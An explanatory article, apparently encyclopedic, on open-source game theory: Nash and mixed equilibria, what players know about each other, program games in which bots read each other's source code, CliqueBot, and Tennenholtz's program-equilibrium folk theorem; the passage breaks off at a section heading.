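# Knowing Another Agent's Algorithm: Source-Code Access in Game Theory and Whether It Is Mind-Reading

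## Games, programs and the question of mind-reading

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as her own. Its standard models specify what each participant can do and what she wants, but leave out how she arrives at a choice. A smaller literature, on the border with computer science, models that process by replacing the participants with computer programs and letting each program read the other's full text before acting. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this area open-source game theory. They intend it to cover institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code.

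A few distinctions determine whether having the complete text of another agent's decision procedure is the most thorough knowledge of that agent one could have. Explaining them requires some vocabulary, most of it from the first chapters of a game theory textbook.

### Players, actions and payoffs

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Numbers called payoffs represent these preferences, with higher payoffs for the combinations a player likes more. Each player chooses an action once and for all, without learning what the others have chosen.

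In game theory, a single action can be a conditional instruction. One of Osborne's examples is to buy 100 shares if a company's stock falls below $10 and otherwise to buy none.

A small table can fully describe a game with two players and two actions each. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff followed by player 2's. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ.

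| Matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. Staying silent is usually called "cooperate" and informing "defect". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

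| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting alone (5) beats mutual cooperation (3), which beats mutual defection (1), which beats cooperating alone (0).

A player's best response is an action that gives her the highest payoff possible against the other player's action. In matching pennies, player 1's best response to heads is heads and player 2's best response to heads is tails. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either action. It yields 5 instead of 3 against cooperation, and 1 instead of 0 against defection.

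A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others'. In symbols, write u₁(a, b) for player 1's payoff when player 1 does a and player 2 does b, and u₂(a, b) for player 2's. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every action a of player 1, and
u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every action b of player 2.

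In the prisoner's dilemma, (cooperate, cooperate) is not an equilibrium because either player could switch and collect 5. Neither are the two mixed cells, where the cooperator gets 0 and could get 1 by switching. Only (defect, defect) is an equilibrium, since a player who switches away from it drops from 1 to 0. It is stable but worse for both players than (cooperate, cooperate), which shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

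Matching pennies has no equilibrium of this kind, because player 2 wants to switch whenever the coins match and player 1 wants to switch whenever they differ.

### Acting by chance

The solution in matching pennies is to let the players randomise. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4, and a pure strategy as one that puts probability 1 on a single action. Players' payoffs are then expected payoffs, the average of the numbers in the cells weighted by how likely each cell is.

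Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Then player 1's expected payoffs are

- from heads: q · (+1) + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1
- from tails: q · (−1) + (1 − q) · (+1) = 1 − 2q

If q is 0.6, player 1 gains an average of 0.2 per game by showing heads and loses 0.2 by showing tails, so her best response is to show heads every time. But then player 2 does best to show tails every time, to which player 1's best response is tails, and the cycle starts again. The same thing happens with any q above one half, and with heads and tails swapped for any q below it. When q is exactly one half, heads and tails both earn player 1 an average of 0. Every reply to a fair coin earns the same, including tossing a fair coin, so it is an equilibrium for both players to toss fair coins. Osborne shows that this is the only equilibrium.

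When the opponent tosses a fair coin, player 1 averages zero whether she always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin herself. Her own fair coin protects her, because an opponent who learns that she favours one side can exploit it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains the better choice even when players randomise. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, whatever q is.

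When outcomes depend on chance, the numbers in a table represent more than a ranking. The 3 for mutual cooperation now means that a player likes mutual cooperation exactly as much as an even gamble between 5 and 1, which also averages 3. Changing the 3s to 4s would keep the ranking the same, but the player would then prefer mutual cooperation to the gamble. In the table used here, the payoff from mutual cooperation (3) is at least the average of the payoffs from defecting alone and cooperating alone (2.5), a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. In games that fail this condition, two players who randomise independently can sometimes both do better than by always cooperating, but that cannot happen here.

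Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma make a useful pair because the value of knowing about the opponent differs so much between them. In matching pennies, a player who knew which side the other was about to show would win every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing whether the opponent will cooperate, defect or toss a coin to decide doesn't change the best response, which is to defect. Knowledge can matter there only if the opponent's action depends in turn on what the opponent knows. Programs allow for such a dependence, unlike ordinary actions.

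### Programs and what they act on

A program is a finite text that determines how an agent acts. Its source code is that text as a programmer writes it, which Critch and colleagues describe as a written specification of how the program will behave. Their simplest example, CooperateBot, is a two-line program that takes the opponent's source code as input, ignores it, and returns "cooperate". DefectBot does the same but returns "defect". To find out what happens when the two meet, one runs each program with the other's source code as input. CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, so their payoffs in the table above are 0 and 5, respectively.

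In a program game, people choose programs to play another game for them, and each program receives the other's source code. The game the programs play, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is the base game. An agent has source-code access if it has the exact and complete text of the program that the other agent will run. A summary of the program, an old version of it, or the owner's promise about its contents does not count.

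CooperateBot is unusual in that its action depends on nothing but its text. Most programs act on something, and it helps to write down what:

action = p(o, s, r)

Here p is the program's code, and o is whatever the program reads about its opponent, which is nothing in an ordinary game and the opponent's full source code in a program game. The program's private state, s, includes all the memories, observations and other inputs that it holds but that are not in its code. Its random bits, r, are the outcomes of any chance device it uses. Together, these four determine the action, because r contains all the randomness.

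This literature has long separated an agent's code from its private state. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with much informal work on decision theory, describes a thought experiment in which the reader is an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a separate string of bits X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output Y. The notation is different, but the division between code and state is the same.

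The distinction matters because p alone often does not determine the action. Take a program for matching pennies that shows whichever side its previous opponent showed. Two copies with identical code can act differently if one last met an opponent who showed heads and the other last met one who showed tails. Someone who has the code knows the rule but cannot predict a copy's next move without access to its memory, even though the program is deterministic.

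The input o causes less trouble of this sort. A program might show heads if its opponent's source code is more than a thousand characters long, and tails otherwise. Its action depends on o, but o is the opponent's own code, so the opponent can predict the action by counting the characters. Prediction is harder when each program's action depends on what the other will do, since then neither has an obvious place to start. Only s and r remain hidden from a code-reader.

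For r, the cleanest case is a program that plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin. In the programming language Python it might look like this:

```
def fair_coin(o, s, r):
    if r[0] == 0:
        return "heads"
    else:
        return "tails"
```

The first line names the program and lists its three inputs. The inputs o and s never appear again, so the opponent's code and the program's own memory have no effect. The expression r[0] is the first random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program shows heads if the bit is 0 and tails if it is 1.

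A reader who has those five lines knows the program's entire decision procedure, but she cannot tell which side it will show in the next game. She can work out its mixed strategy, which is one half on each side, and by the arithmetic above, every reply she could make has an expected payoff of 0. If she could also see the first bit of r, she would win a dollar every time.

So a program, its mixed strategy and its coin flips are different objects. The mixed strategy is the probability that the program takes each action as r varies, with o and s held fixed. It contains less information than the code, since many different source texts produce the same probabilities. The code does not contain the coin flips.

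It also matters when the coin is tossed. Suppose that instead of submitting the program above, a player tosses a coin at home, then submits a program that always shows heads or one that always shows tails, depending on the result. An opponent who can't read the program faces the same even chance as before, but one with source-code access now wins every game, because the text reveals the result of the toss. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibria, lets programs randomise while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues use deterministic programs and let the designers randomise in choosing among them. Osborne makes a related observation about people. A player who meets a random member of a population can't tell whether everyone in it tosses a coin or half always show heads and half always show tails. A player who could read that member's code could tell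 which.

### Telepathy

In 2012, a discussion on LessWrong turned to programs that read each other's source code and act on timeless decision theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) sets out the view that an agent should decide as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* page, functional decision theory has since replaced it. One participant suggested that "telepathic" would be a better word than "timeless", since a player with the opponent's source code can read the opponent's mind. Others objected, one of them arguing that two agents who know each other's strategies may still be unable to predict each other's coin flips. In the notation above, the question is whether an agent that has p, but perhaps neither s nor r, has read the other agent's mind.

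## What players normally know about each other

Even when players can't read each other's code, game theorists usually assume that each player knows which actions the other can take and how the other values every outcome. In the course notes *Bayesian Equilibrium*, Peters includes matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma among the games in which the players' preferences are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Economists call these "games of complete information."

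The assumption that players know each other's preferences is often unrealistic. Osborne's (2018) lecture slides on Bayesian games, which drop this assumption, open with a player who doesn't know whether the other player wants to go out with her. Theorists model her uncertainty by giving the other player several possible "types", one for each possibility she can't rule out, and letting her assign a probability to each.

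Complete information doesn't include what the other player will do. In matching pennies, both players know the payoff table, but it doesn't help either of them guess which side the other will show. Chess players know the rules and that both sides want to win, and they can see every move made so far, but a player who sacrifices her bishop doesn't have to explain her plan. In the formula action = p(o, s, r), complete information covers the base game but not p, s or r.

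People do confuse the two. In one online discussion of open-source game theory, a participant argued that the standard theory already assumes something like shared source code, because theorists pose the prisoner's dilemma as a game of complete information with nothing hidden. Another participant found this outlandish and went through textbook definitions, which mention payoffs, available actions and rules. The confusion came partly from Wikipedia, which listed "strategies" among the things that all players know. A third participant explained that this means the strategies each player could choose, not the one she has chosen.

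### How much knowledge an equilibrium takes

A better excuse for the confusion is that economists have often defended Nash equilibrium by supposing that the players somehow know each other's strategies. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, collect more than a dozen examples of such writing, including some of their own. They then work out how much the players need to know, which is less than common knowledge of the strategies.

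In their simplest result, each of two players is rational, meaning that she maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, and knows her own payoffs and the other player's choice. The two choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to a choice that the player knows. Neither player needs to know that the other knows her choice.

Aumann and Brandenburger add that players who randomise need to know each other's probabilities but not the outcome of the randomisation. The distinction between a mixed strategy and the coin flips behind it therefore matters even without programs.

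Their main results rest on another reading of mixed strategies. On this reading nobody randomises. Each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it, which the authors call a conjecture. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know

- both players' payoffs,
- that both players are rational, and
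- both players' conjectures.

"Know" here means "assign probability 1 to", and a single level of knowledge is enough.

The proof has two players, Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, what she expects him to do, and that she is rational, so he can consider an action of hers possible only if it is a best response to what she expects of him. The same holds for the actions she considers possible for him. Each player's conjecture about the other therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other's conjecture, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires.

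In matching pennies, suppose Rowena wins if the coins match, Colin wins if they differ, and Colin thinks Rowena will show heads with probability 0.6. His best response is tails. Rowena knows his conjecture and knows that he is rational, so she is certain that he will show tails, and her best response is also tails. But Colin knows that she is certain of this, so he must give heads a probability of zero, which contradicts his conjecture of 0.6. Any conjecture other than even chances leads to a similar contradiction. This holds even if neither player chooses at random. Rowena may have already decided on heads, as long as Colin can't tell.

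Aumann and Brandenburger admit that assuming players know what others will do is a strong assumption, and they ask whether anyone could know what others think. Their example is a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics about how customers bargain and knows what those statistics show, so she knows what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of the example, and it seems to fit large anonymous markets better than a meeting between two particular agents.

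The result for three or more players needs stronger assumptions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this literature, ends by expressing dissatisfaction with such justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior. Those doubts don't apply to the two-player theorem, which doesn't assume a common prior. The conditions aren't necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little.

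Knowing an opponent's beliefs is also different from knowing his decision procedure. Rowena can meet all the conditions of the theorem without knowing how Colin chooses between two actions he likes equally. In matching pennies he likes both sides equally, so she can't predict which one he will show.

### When the opponent finds out

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) established game theory, asked what would happen to a player whose opponent found out her strategy. Their answer concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

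They replace the original game, in which the players choose without knowing each other's choice, with two auxiliary games in which the players choose in turn. In the minorant game, player 1 chooses first and player 2 learns her choice before making his own. In the majorant game, player 2 chooses first and player 1 learns his choice before making hers. Everything else stays the same. Extra knowledge can't hurt the player who chooses last in a zero-sum game, so player 1 does at least as well in the majorant game as in the minorant game. The original game's value to her should lie between the values of these two games.

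In matching pennies, the outcomes of the two games are as far apart as the payoffs allow. In the minorant game, player 2 sees player 1's coin and shows the other side, so player 1 always loses a dollar. In the majorant game, she wins a dollar.

Now suppose the players choose mixed strategies in the auxiliary games. In the minorant game, player 2 then learns player 1's probabilities but still doesn't see her coin. If she shows heads with probability x, she earns 2x − 1 on average when he replies with heads and 1 − 2x when he replies with tails. He picks whichever is worse for her, so she gets −|2x − 1|.

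| Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | −1 |
| 0.6 | tails | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | either | 0 |
| 0.4 | heads | −0.2 |
| 0 | heads | −1 |

By flipping a fair coin, player 1 can raise her result in the minorant game from −1 to 0. By the same argument, player 2 can use a fair coin in the majorant game to lower player 1's result from +1 to 0. Both games now give the same result, so it no longer matters which player finds out the other's strategy.

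Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann’s Minimax Theorem* gives it in words: the most that one player can guarantee herself on average equals the least to which the other can hold her, and each has a mixed strategy that achieves this. In symbols, let U(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff when she uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. Then

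max over x of (min over y of U(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of U(x, y)).

The left side is player 1's result in the minorant game and the right side is her result in the majorant game.

An optimal mix can favor one option over the other. Theorem of the Day has an example in which Alice and Bob each pick red or blue, and Alice's payoffs depend on two numbers, r and b. With r = 1 and b = 3, Alice's payoffs, which are Bob's losses, are as follows.

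| Payoff to Alice | Bob: red | Bob: blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: red** | 4 | −2 |
| **Alice: blue** | −6 | 4 |

If Bob finds out that Alice has picked red, she loses 2, and if he finds out that she has picked blue, she loses 6. If he finds out that she is tossing a fair coin, he picks red and she loses 1 on average. Her optimal mix is red with probability 5/8, which earns her an average of 4 · 5/8 − 6 · 3/8 = 0.25 if Bob picks red and −2 · 5/8 + 4 · 3/8 = 0.25 if he picks blue. Bob can't exploit this mix even if he knows the probabilities. Keeping them secret wouldn't earn her more against a competent Bob either, because he can pick red with probability 3/8, which holds her to an average of 0.25 whatever she does.

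Secrecy matters again once a player tries to earn more than this. If Alice learns that Bob always picks red, she can pick red every time and earn 4. But she can't safely publish that strategy, because if Bob reads it, he will switch to blue and take 2 from her.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a more practical account of the same defence. An adversary might anticipate a player by reasoning from her position, spotting regularities in her past behaviour, or exploiting a bias she doesn't know she has. If a chance device makes the choice, the adversary has nothing to reason out or spot. But Schelling points out that the adversary must not have access to the device, the records of its result, or any preparations the result requires. A general who tosses a coin to choose between two beaches gains little if the enemy can watch where the landing craft assemble, because the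 result has by then passed from the general's private state into the world.

### Where it pays to be foreseen

The argument for publishing an optimal mix depends on the players' interests being exactly opposed, and in the game of Chicken they aren't. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

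| Chicken | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose driver 2 can foresee what driver 1 will do, and driver 1 knows it. If driver 1 swerves, driver 2 will go straight, and she will get 2. If she goes straight, he will swerve, since 2 is better for him than 1, and she will get 4. So she goes straight, and he has to swerve despite his perfect foresight.

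Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of a 1983 book on games between people and a superior being. He counts 78 structurally distinct games in which two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes. Chicken and five others are vulnerable to the paradox, in which the ordinary player gets her best outcome and the omniscient player gets an inferior one. The paradox arises only if one player is omniscient and the other knows it. A driver who could foresee his opponent's move without her knowing it would not have this problem, because he would go straight if she intended to swerve.

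Brams thinks that new rules can resolve the paradox of the omniscient player. In his theory of moves, the first choices only set a starting point, from which the players can move and countermove before the game ends. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Brams resolves the paradox by changing the game. If each driver chooses once and the crash is final, the argument above still holds.

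A player doesn't need to be clever to win Chicken. A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* observed that a rock resting on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent opponent. A two-line program that ignores its input and returns "straight" would do as well, as long as the opponent reads it and prefers losing to crashing.

Mixed strategies are no safer to publish in Chicken. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and driver 2 swerves with probability q, driver 1 earns on average 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q by swerving and 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q by going straight. These are equal when q is one half, so Chicken has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability one half and averages 2.5.

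If driver 1 publishes her fair-coin strategy, driver 2 gets 2.5 whichever way he replies, but she averages 3.5 if he swerves and only 1.5 if he goes straight. In a zero-sum game, her payoff would also be the same either way, because it would be his with the sign reversed. She does better by publishing a strategy of going straight slightly more than half the time, which makes swerving his only best response and gives her slightly more than 3.5. She does best by publishing that she will certainly go straight.

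Schelling concludes that in games mixing conflict with common interest, players often want others to anticipate them correctly. Randomising is still useful in such games, though not mainly for hiding one's intentions. It can share out things that can't be split, as when a government that needs only some of its eligible citizens as soldiers holds a draft lottery.

It can also scale down a threat, as Schelling works out in detail. One player, Column, can comply or defy. If he complies, he gets 0 and the other player, Row, gets 1. If he defies and Row does not punish him, he gets 1 and Row gets 0. Row can threaten to punish defiance, but if Row did so, Column would lose 4 and Row would lose 20. Suppose also that the threat has a 10% chance of failing whatever its size, perhaps because Column never hears of it.

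- **Row makes no threat.** Column defies and Row gets 0.
- **Row threatens certain punishment.** Column complies unless the threat fails. Row averages 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 20 = −1.1, which is worse than making no threat.
- **Row threatens a 25% chance of punishment.** Defying now earns Column 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 4 = −0.25 on average, so he still complies unless the threat fails. Row averages 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 0.25 · 20 = 0.4.

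The 25% threat works only if Column knows the probability, so Row has reason to publish it. But Column must not be able to predict the lottery's outcome, because he would defy Row whenever he knew he would be spared.

### Why toss the coin at all?

In matching pennies, every reply to an opponent who flips a fair coin earns the same on average, so a player facing one has no reason to randomise too. On a view that goes back to John Harsanyi, she doesn't. Small private differences between players determine what each does, and a player's choice looks random only to her opponent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that randomising conceals what she will do, but this matters only if her opponent might otherwise find out, and the ordinary model includes no chance of that.

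Robson (1990), in *An "Informationally Robust Equilibrium" For Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Games*, built that chance into a stricter version of Nash equilibrium. Reijnierse, Borm and Voorneveld (2003), in *Informationally Robust Equilibria*, explain it in terms of a leak, in which one player's action has a small probability of becoming known to the other before the other decides. An equilibrium is informationally robust if it is the limit of equilibria of such leaky games as the probability of a leak shrinks to zero.

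In Chicken, suppose each driver thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her choice will leak. If she has chosen to swerve, a leak leaves her with 2, and if she has chosen to go straight, it gets her 4. With q again the chance that an uninformed opponent swerves, she is indifferent when

0.9 · (2 + q) + 0.1 · 2 = 0.9 · (1 + 3q) + 0.1 · 4,

which gives a q of about 0.39. The prospect of a leak makes both drivers bolder, since going straight is the choice that each would like the other to discover. As the chance of a leak falls to zero, q returns to one half, so the fair-coin equilibrium passes the test. More generally, a small leak breaks ties. A player who would otherwise be indifferent between two actions now favours the one that goes better when the opponent sees it coming.

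This still doesn't give a player a reason to toss a coin in matching pennies. If her action leaks, she loses a dollar however she chose it. Suppose the chance of a leak is one in ten and her opponent otherwise shows each side equally often. She then loses ten cents on average whether she always shows heads or tosses a coin.

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, change what the opponent discovers. In their model he may find out a player's mixed strategy, and players differ in how likely they think this is. A player's type, in the sense used for Bayesian games, is the probability she assigns to being found out. Call it t. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads with probability x then averages

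(1 − t) · 0 − t · |2x − 1| = −t · |2x − 1|.

When t is 0.1, always showing heads loses 0.1, a 60/40 mix loses 0.02 and a fair coin loses nothing. For any t above zero, the fair coin is strictly better than any other strategy. It protects a player against an opponent who might learn the player's probabilities, but not against one who might learn how the coin lands. Researchers who study simulation games, in which one player can predict the other before acting, must make the same distinction.

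Reny and Robson prove that for almost every two-player game, and any equilibrium of it that meets a standard regularity condition, their model has a nearby equilibrium in which almost every type strictly prefers what it does. They conclude that a mixed strategy combines a player's deliberate randomisation with her opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation she is using. The deliberate randomisation comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's explanation, and the opponent's uncertainty from Harsanyi's.

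The proportions vary from game to game. In matching pennies, every type with any fear of discovery tosses the same fair coin, so the opponent is uncertain only about how it lands. In Chicken, the types differ. A driver who thinks discovery is likely goes straight, because an opponent who discovers this will swerve. Drivers who think discovery is almost impossible swerve, because uninformed opponents go straight slightly more than half the time. Some in between may randomise. To an opponent who doesn't know which type he faces, the driver's choice looks close to a fair coin toss, even though many drivers don't randomise.

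Reny and Robson also show that deliberate randomising isn't unusual. For example, a player does it whenever best responses cycle among the actions that an equilibrium uses. In matching pennies, the player who wants a mismatch answers heads with tails, the player who wants a match answers tails with tails, and so on back to the start. In Chicken, best responses stop changing once one driver goes straight and the other swerves.

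## Games in which programs read each other's source code

In the leaky games that Robson and Reny studied, an opponent might find out a player's action or her probabilities of choosing each action. A program game reveals more, because each program receives the other's whole text, including instructions for opponents it will never meet.

### How a program game works

Players 1 and 2 each submit a program, p₁ and p₂, without seeing what the other submits. In the notation introduced earlier, and with nothing in the private state s, the programs' actions in the base game are

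a₁ = p₁(p₂, r₁) and a₂ = p₂(p₁, r₂).

Write U₁(p₁, p₂) for player 1's expected payoff, averaged over the random bits, and U₂(p₁, p₂) for player 2's. The pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every program p₁ that player 1 could submit, and
U₂(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₂(p₁\*, p₂) for every program p₂ that player 2 could submit.

This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium with programs in place of actions. The name comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), where programs return probabilities, such as (1, 0) for certain cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) instead uses deterministic programs that receive random numbers as an extra input, which is the convention followed here.

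The definition only works if every pair of programs produces a pair of actions. A program that predicts its opponent's action by running the opponent's code may run forever if the opponent does the same. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops, and he gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits an invalid program. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imposes a time limit. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, assigns each player a default action, which applies if her program never stops or returns nonsense.

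### CliqueBot

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore what they read. A third program, CliqueBot, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else:

```
def clique_bot(o, s, r):
    if o == MY_SOURCE:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

MY_SOURCE stands for the program's own text. If the players can submit only these three programs, the program game has the following payoffs.

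| Program game | Player 2: CooperateBot | Player 2: DefectBot | Player 2: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two of the nine cells are equilibria. If both players submit DefectBot, each gets 1 and neither can get more by switching. If both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, and a player who switches gets 1 with DefectBot or 0 with CooperateBot. When DefectBot meets CliqueBot, the player who submitted DefectBot could get 3 by switching to CliqueBot, so that cell is not an equilibrium.

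Both equilibria remain when the players can submit any program. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a LessWrong post, proves this for CliqueBot in a few lines. CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so a player who deviates gets 0 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects, both less than the 3 she gets by submitting CliqueBot. The DefectBot equilibrium holds because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot.

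So the players can reach mutual cooperation in an equilibrium of the program game, although it isn't an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, another forum post, points out that every Nash equilibrium of the base game also has a matching program equilibrium. To reach it, the players can submit programs that ignore their input.

Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of MIRROR, his version of CliqueBot, and five copies of DefectBot, a program that always defects. Each program plays the other nine once, and the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The MIRROR programs finish with 13 points each and the defectors with 9, because each MIRROR program cooperates with its four copies. But the ranking depends on which programs enter. A program that cooperates only with DefectBot would raise DefectBot's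 score, while MIRROR would get only the mutual-defection payoff from playing it.

CliqueBot also has to recognize its own text. A program can't contain a complete copy of itself for comparison, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the program in two halves. The first half contains instructions, and the second half repeats them in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and continues with the same text in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes. Howard does this first in English and then in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by giving every program a built-in way to refer to its own text.

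### One extra space

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, but player 2's copy has an extra space at the end of a line. The two programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and the players get 1 each instead of 3. Renaming a variable would have the same effect. Howard saw that a population of such programs could split into groups that cooperate only among themselves, even though the groups differ only minutely. Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria extremely fragile because such small differences prevent cooperation.

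Much of the difficulty is that the players have to agree on a text beforehand. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two parties choosing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely after a conversation, even a non-binding one. CliqueBot is therefore more plausible as a contract between acquaintances than as a way for strangers to cooperate.

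Howard suggests comparing only the part of each program that handles the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then differ in every other respect and still cooperate. He uses this to answer the objection that two identical programs are one individual, so no game takes place between them. He also describes two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. The players would still need to agree on matching texts in advance. More tolerant programs run the opponent's code or prove something about it to find out what the opponent will do, and respond to that instead of to how its code is written.

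### From one program to a theorem

Several people arrived at CliqueBot independently. Just before his paper was printed, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had obtained the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard credits the underlying idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text, here the player's program, as a single number.

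Rubinstein extended the result beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In his machine game, each player chooses a machine that receives a description of the other player's machine. He calls an outcome enforceable if each player has an action that limits the other to at most their payoff from that outcome. Two machines that recognise each other can sustain any enforceable outcome in equilibrium, since each can punish a player who submits a different machine. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is enforceable because defecting limits the other player to 1. Matching pennies has no enforceable outcome, because whichever side of the coin the opponent plays, the player who loses a dollar has a reply that does better.

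Tennenholtz removed this limitation by letting programs randomise. He also defined exactly which programs are allowed and connected the idea to John von Neumann's description of the computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file to read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

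His main theorem tells us which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. Let v₁ be the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when she replies as well as possible to his mixed strategy:

v₁ = min over y of (max over a of u₁(a, y)).

Here y is a mixed strategy of player 2 and a is an action of player 1. Define v₂ in the same way for player 2. A pair of payoffs (w₁, w₂) arises in some program equilibrium if and only if

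- it is feasible, meaning that some pair of independent mixed strategies yields it, and
- it is individually rational, meaning that w₁ ≥ v₁ and w₂ ≥ v₂.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for games that the same players repeat many times. In those games, a player can punish a defection in a later round. In a program game, players write the punishment into their programs' source code beforehand.

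The theorem's proof starts with mixed strategies that yield the desired payoffs. Both players submit the same program, which checks whether the opponent's program has identical text. If it does, the program plays its own player's strategy. If not, it plays the mixed strategy that holds the opponent to v₁ or v₂. The two copies can act differently because each also receives the number of the player it represents. A player who submits any other program gets no more than her v, so she gains nothing by switching. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than her v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she has a mixed strategy that guarantees her that much, and she can submit a program that plays it regardless of the opponent's program.

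In the prisoner's dilemma, v is 1 for both players, so the theorem covers (3, 3) and many lopsided results. For example, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Two programs can enforce this because player 1 would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. But she can't end up with 0 in equilibrium.

In Chicken, with the ranks as payoffs, v is 2, because a driver who goes straight holds the other to at most 2. Both drivers can get 3 by submitting a program that swerves for an exact copy of itself and otherwise goes straight. In matching pennies, the payoffs add up to zero and v is 0 for both players, so the only possible equilibrium payoffs are (0, 0). Source-code access helps neither player, as long as the programs choose heads or tails at random while they run.

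The theorem tells us what programs can sustain, but not which program anyone will submit. Mutual defection is still on the list.

### Correlated payoffs

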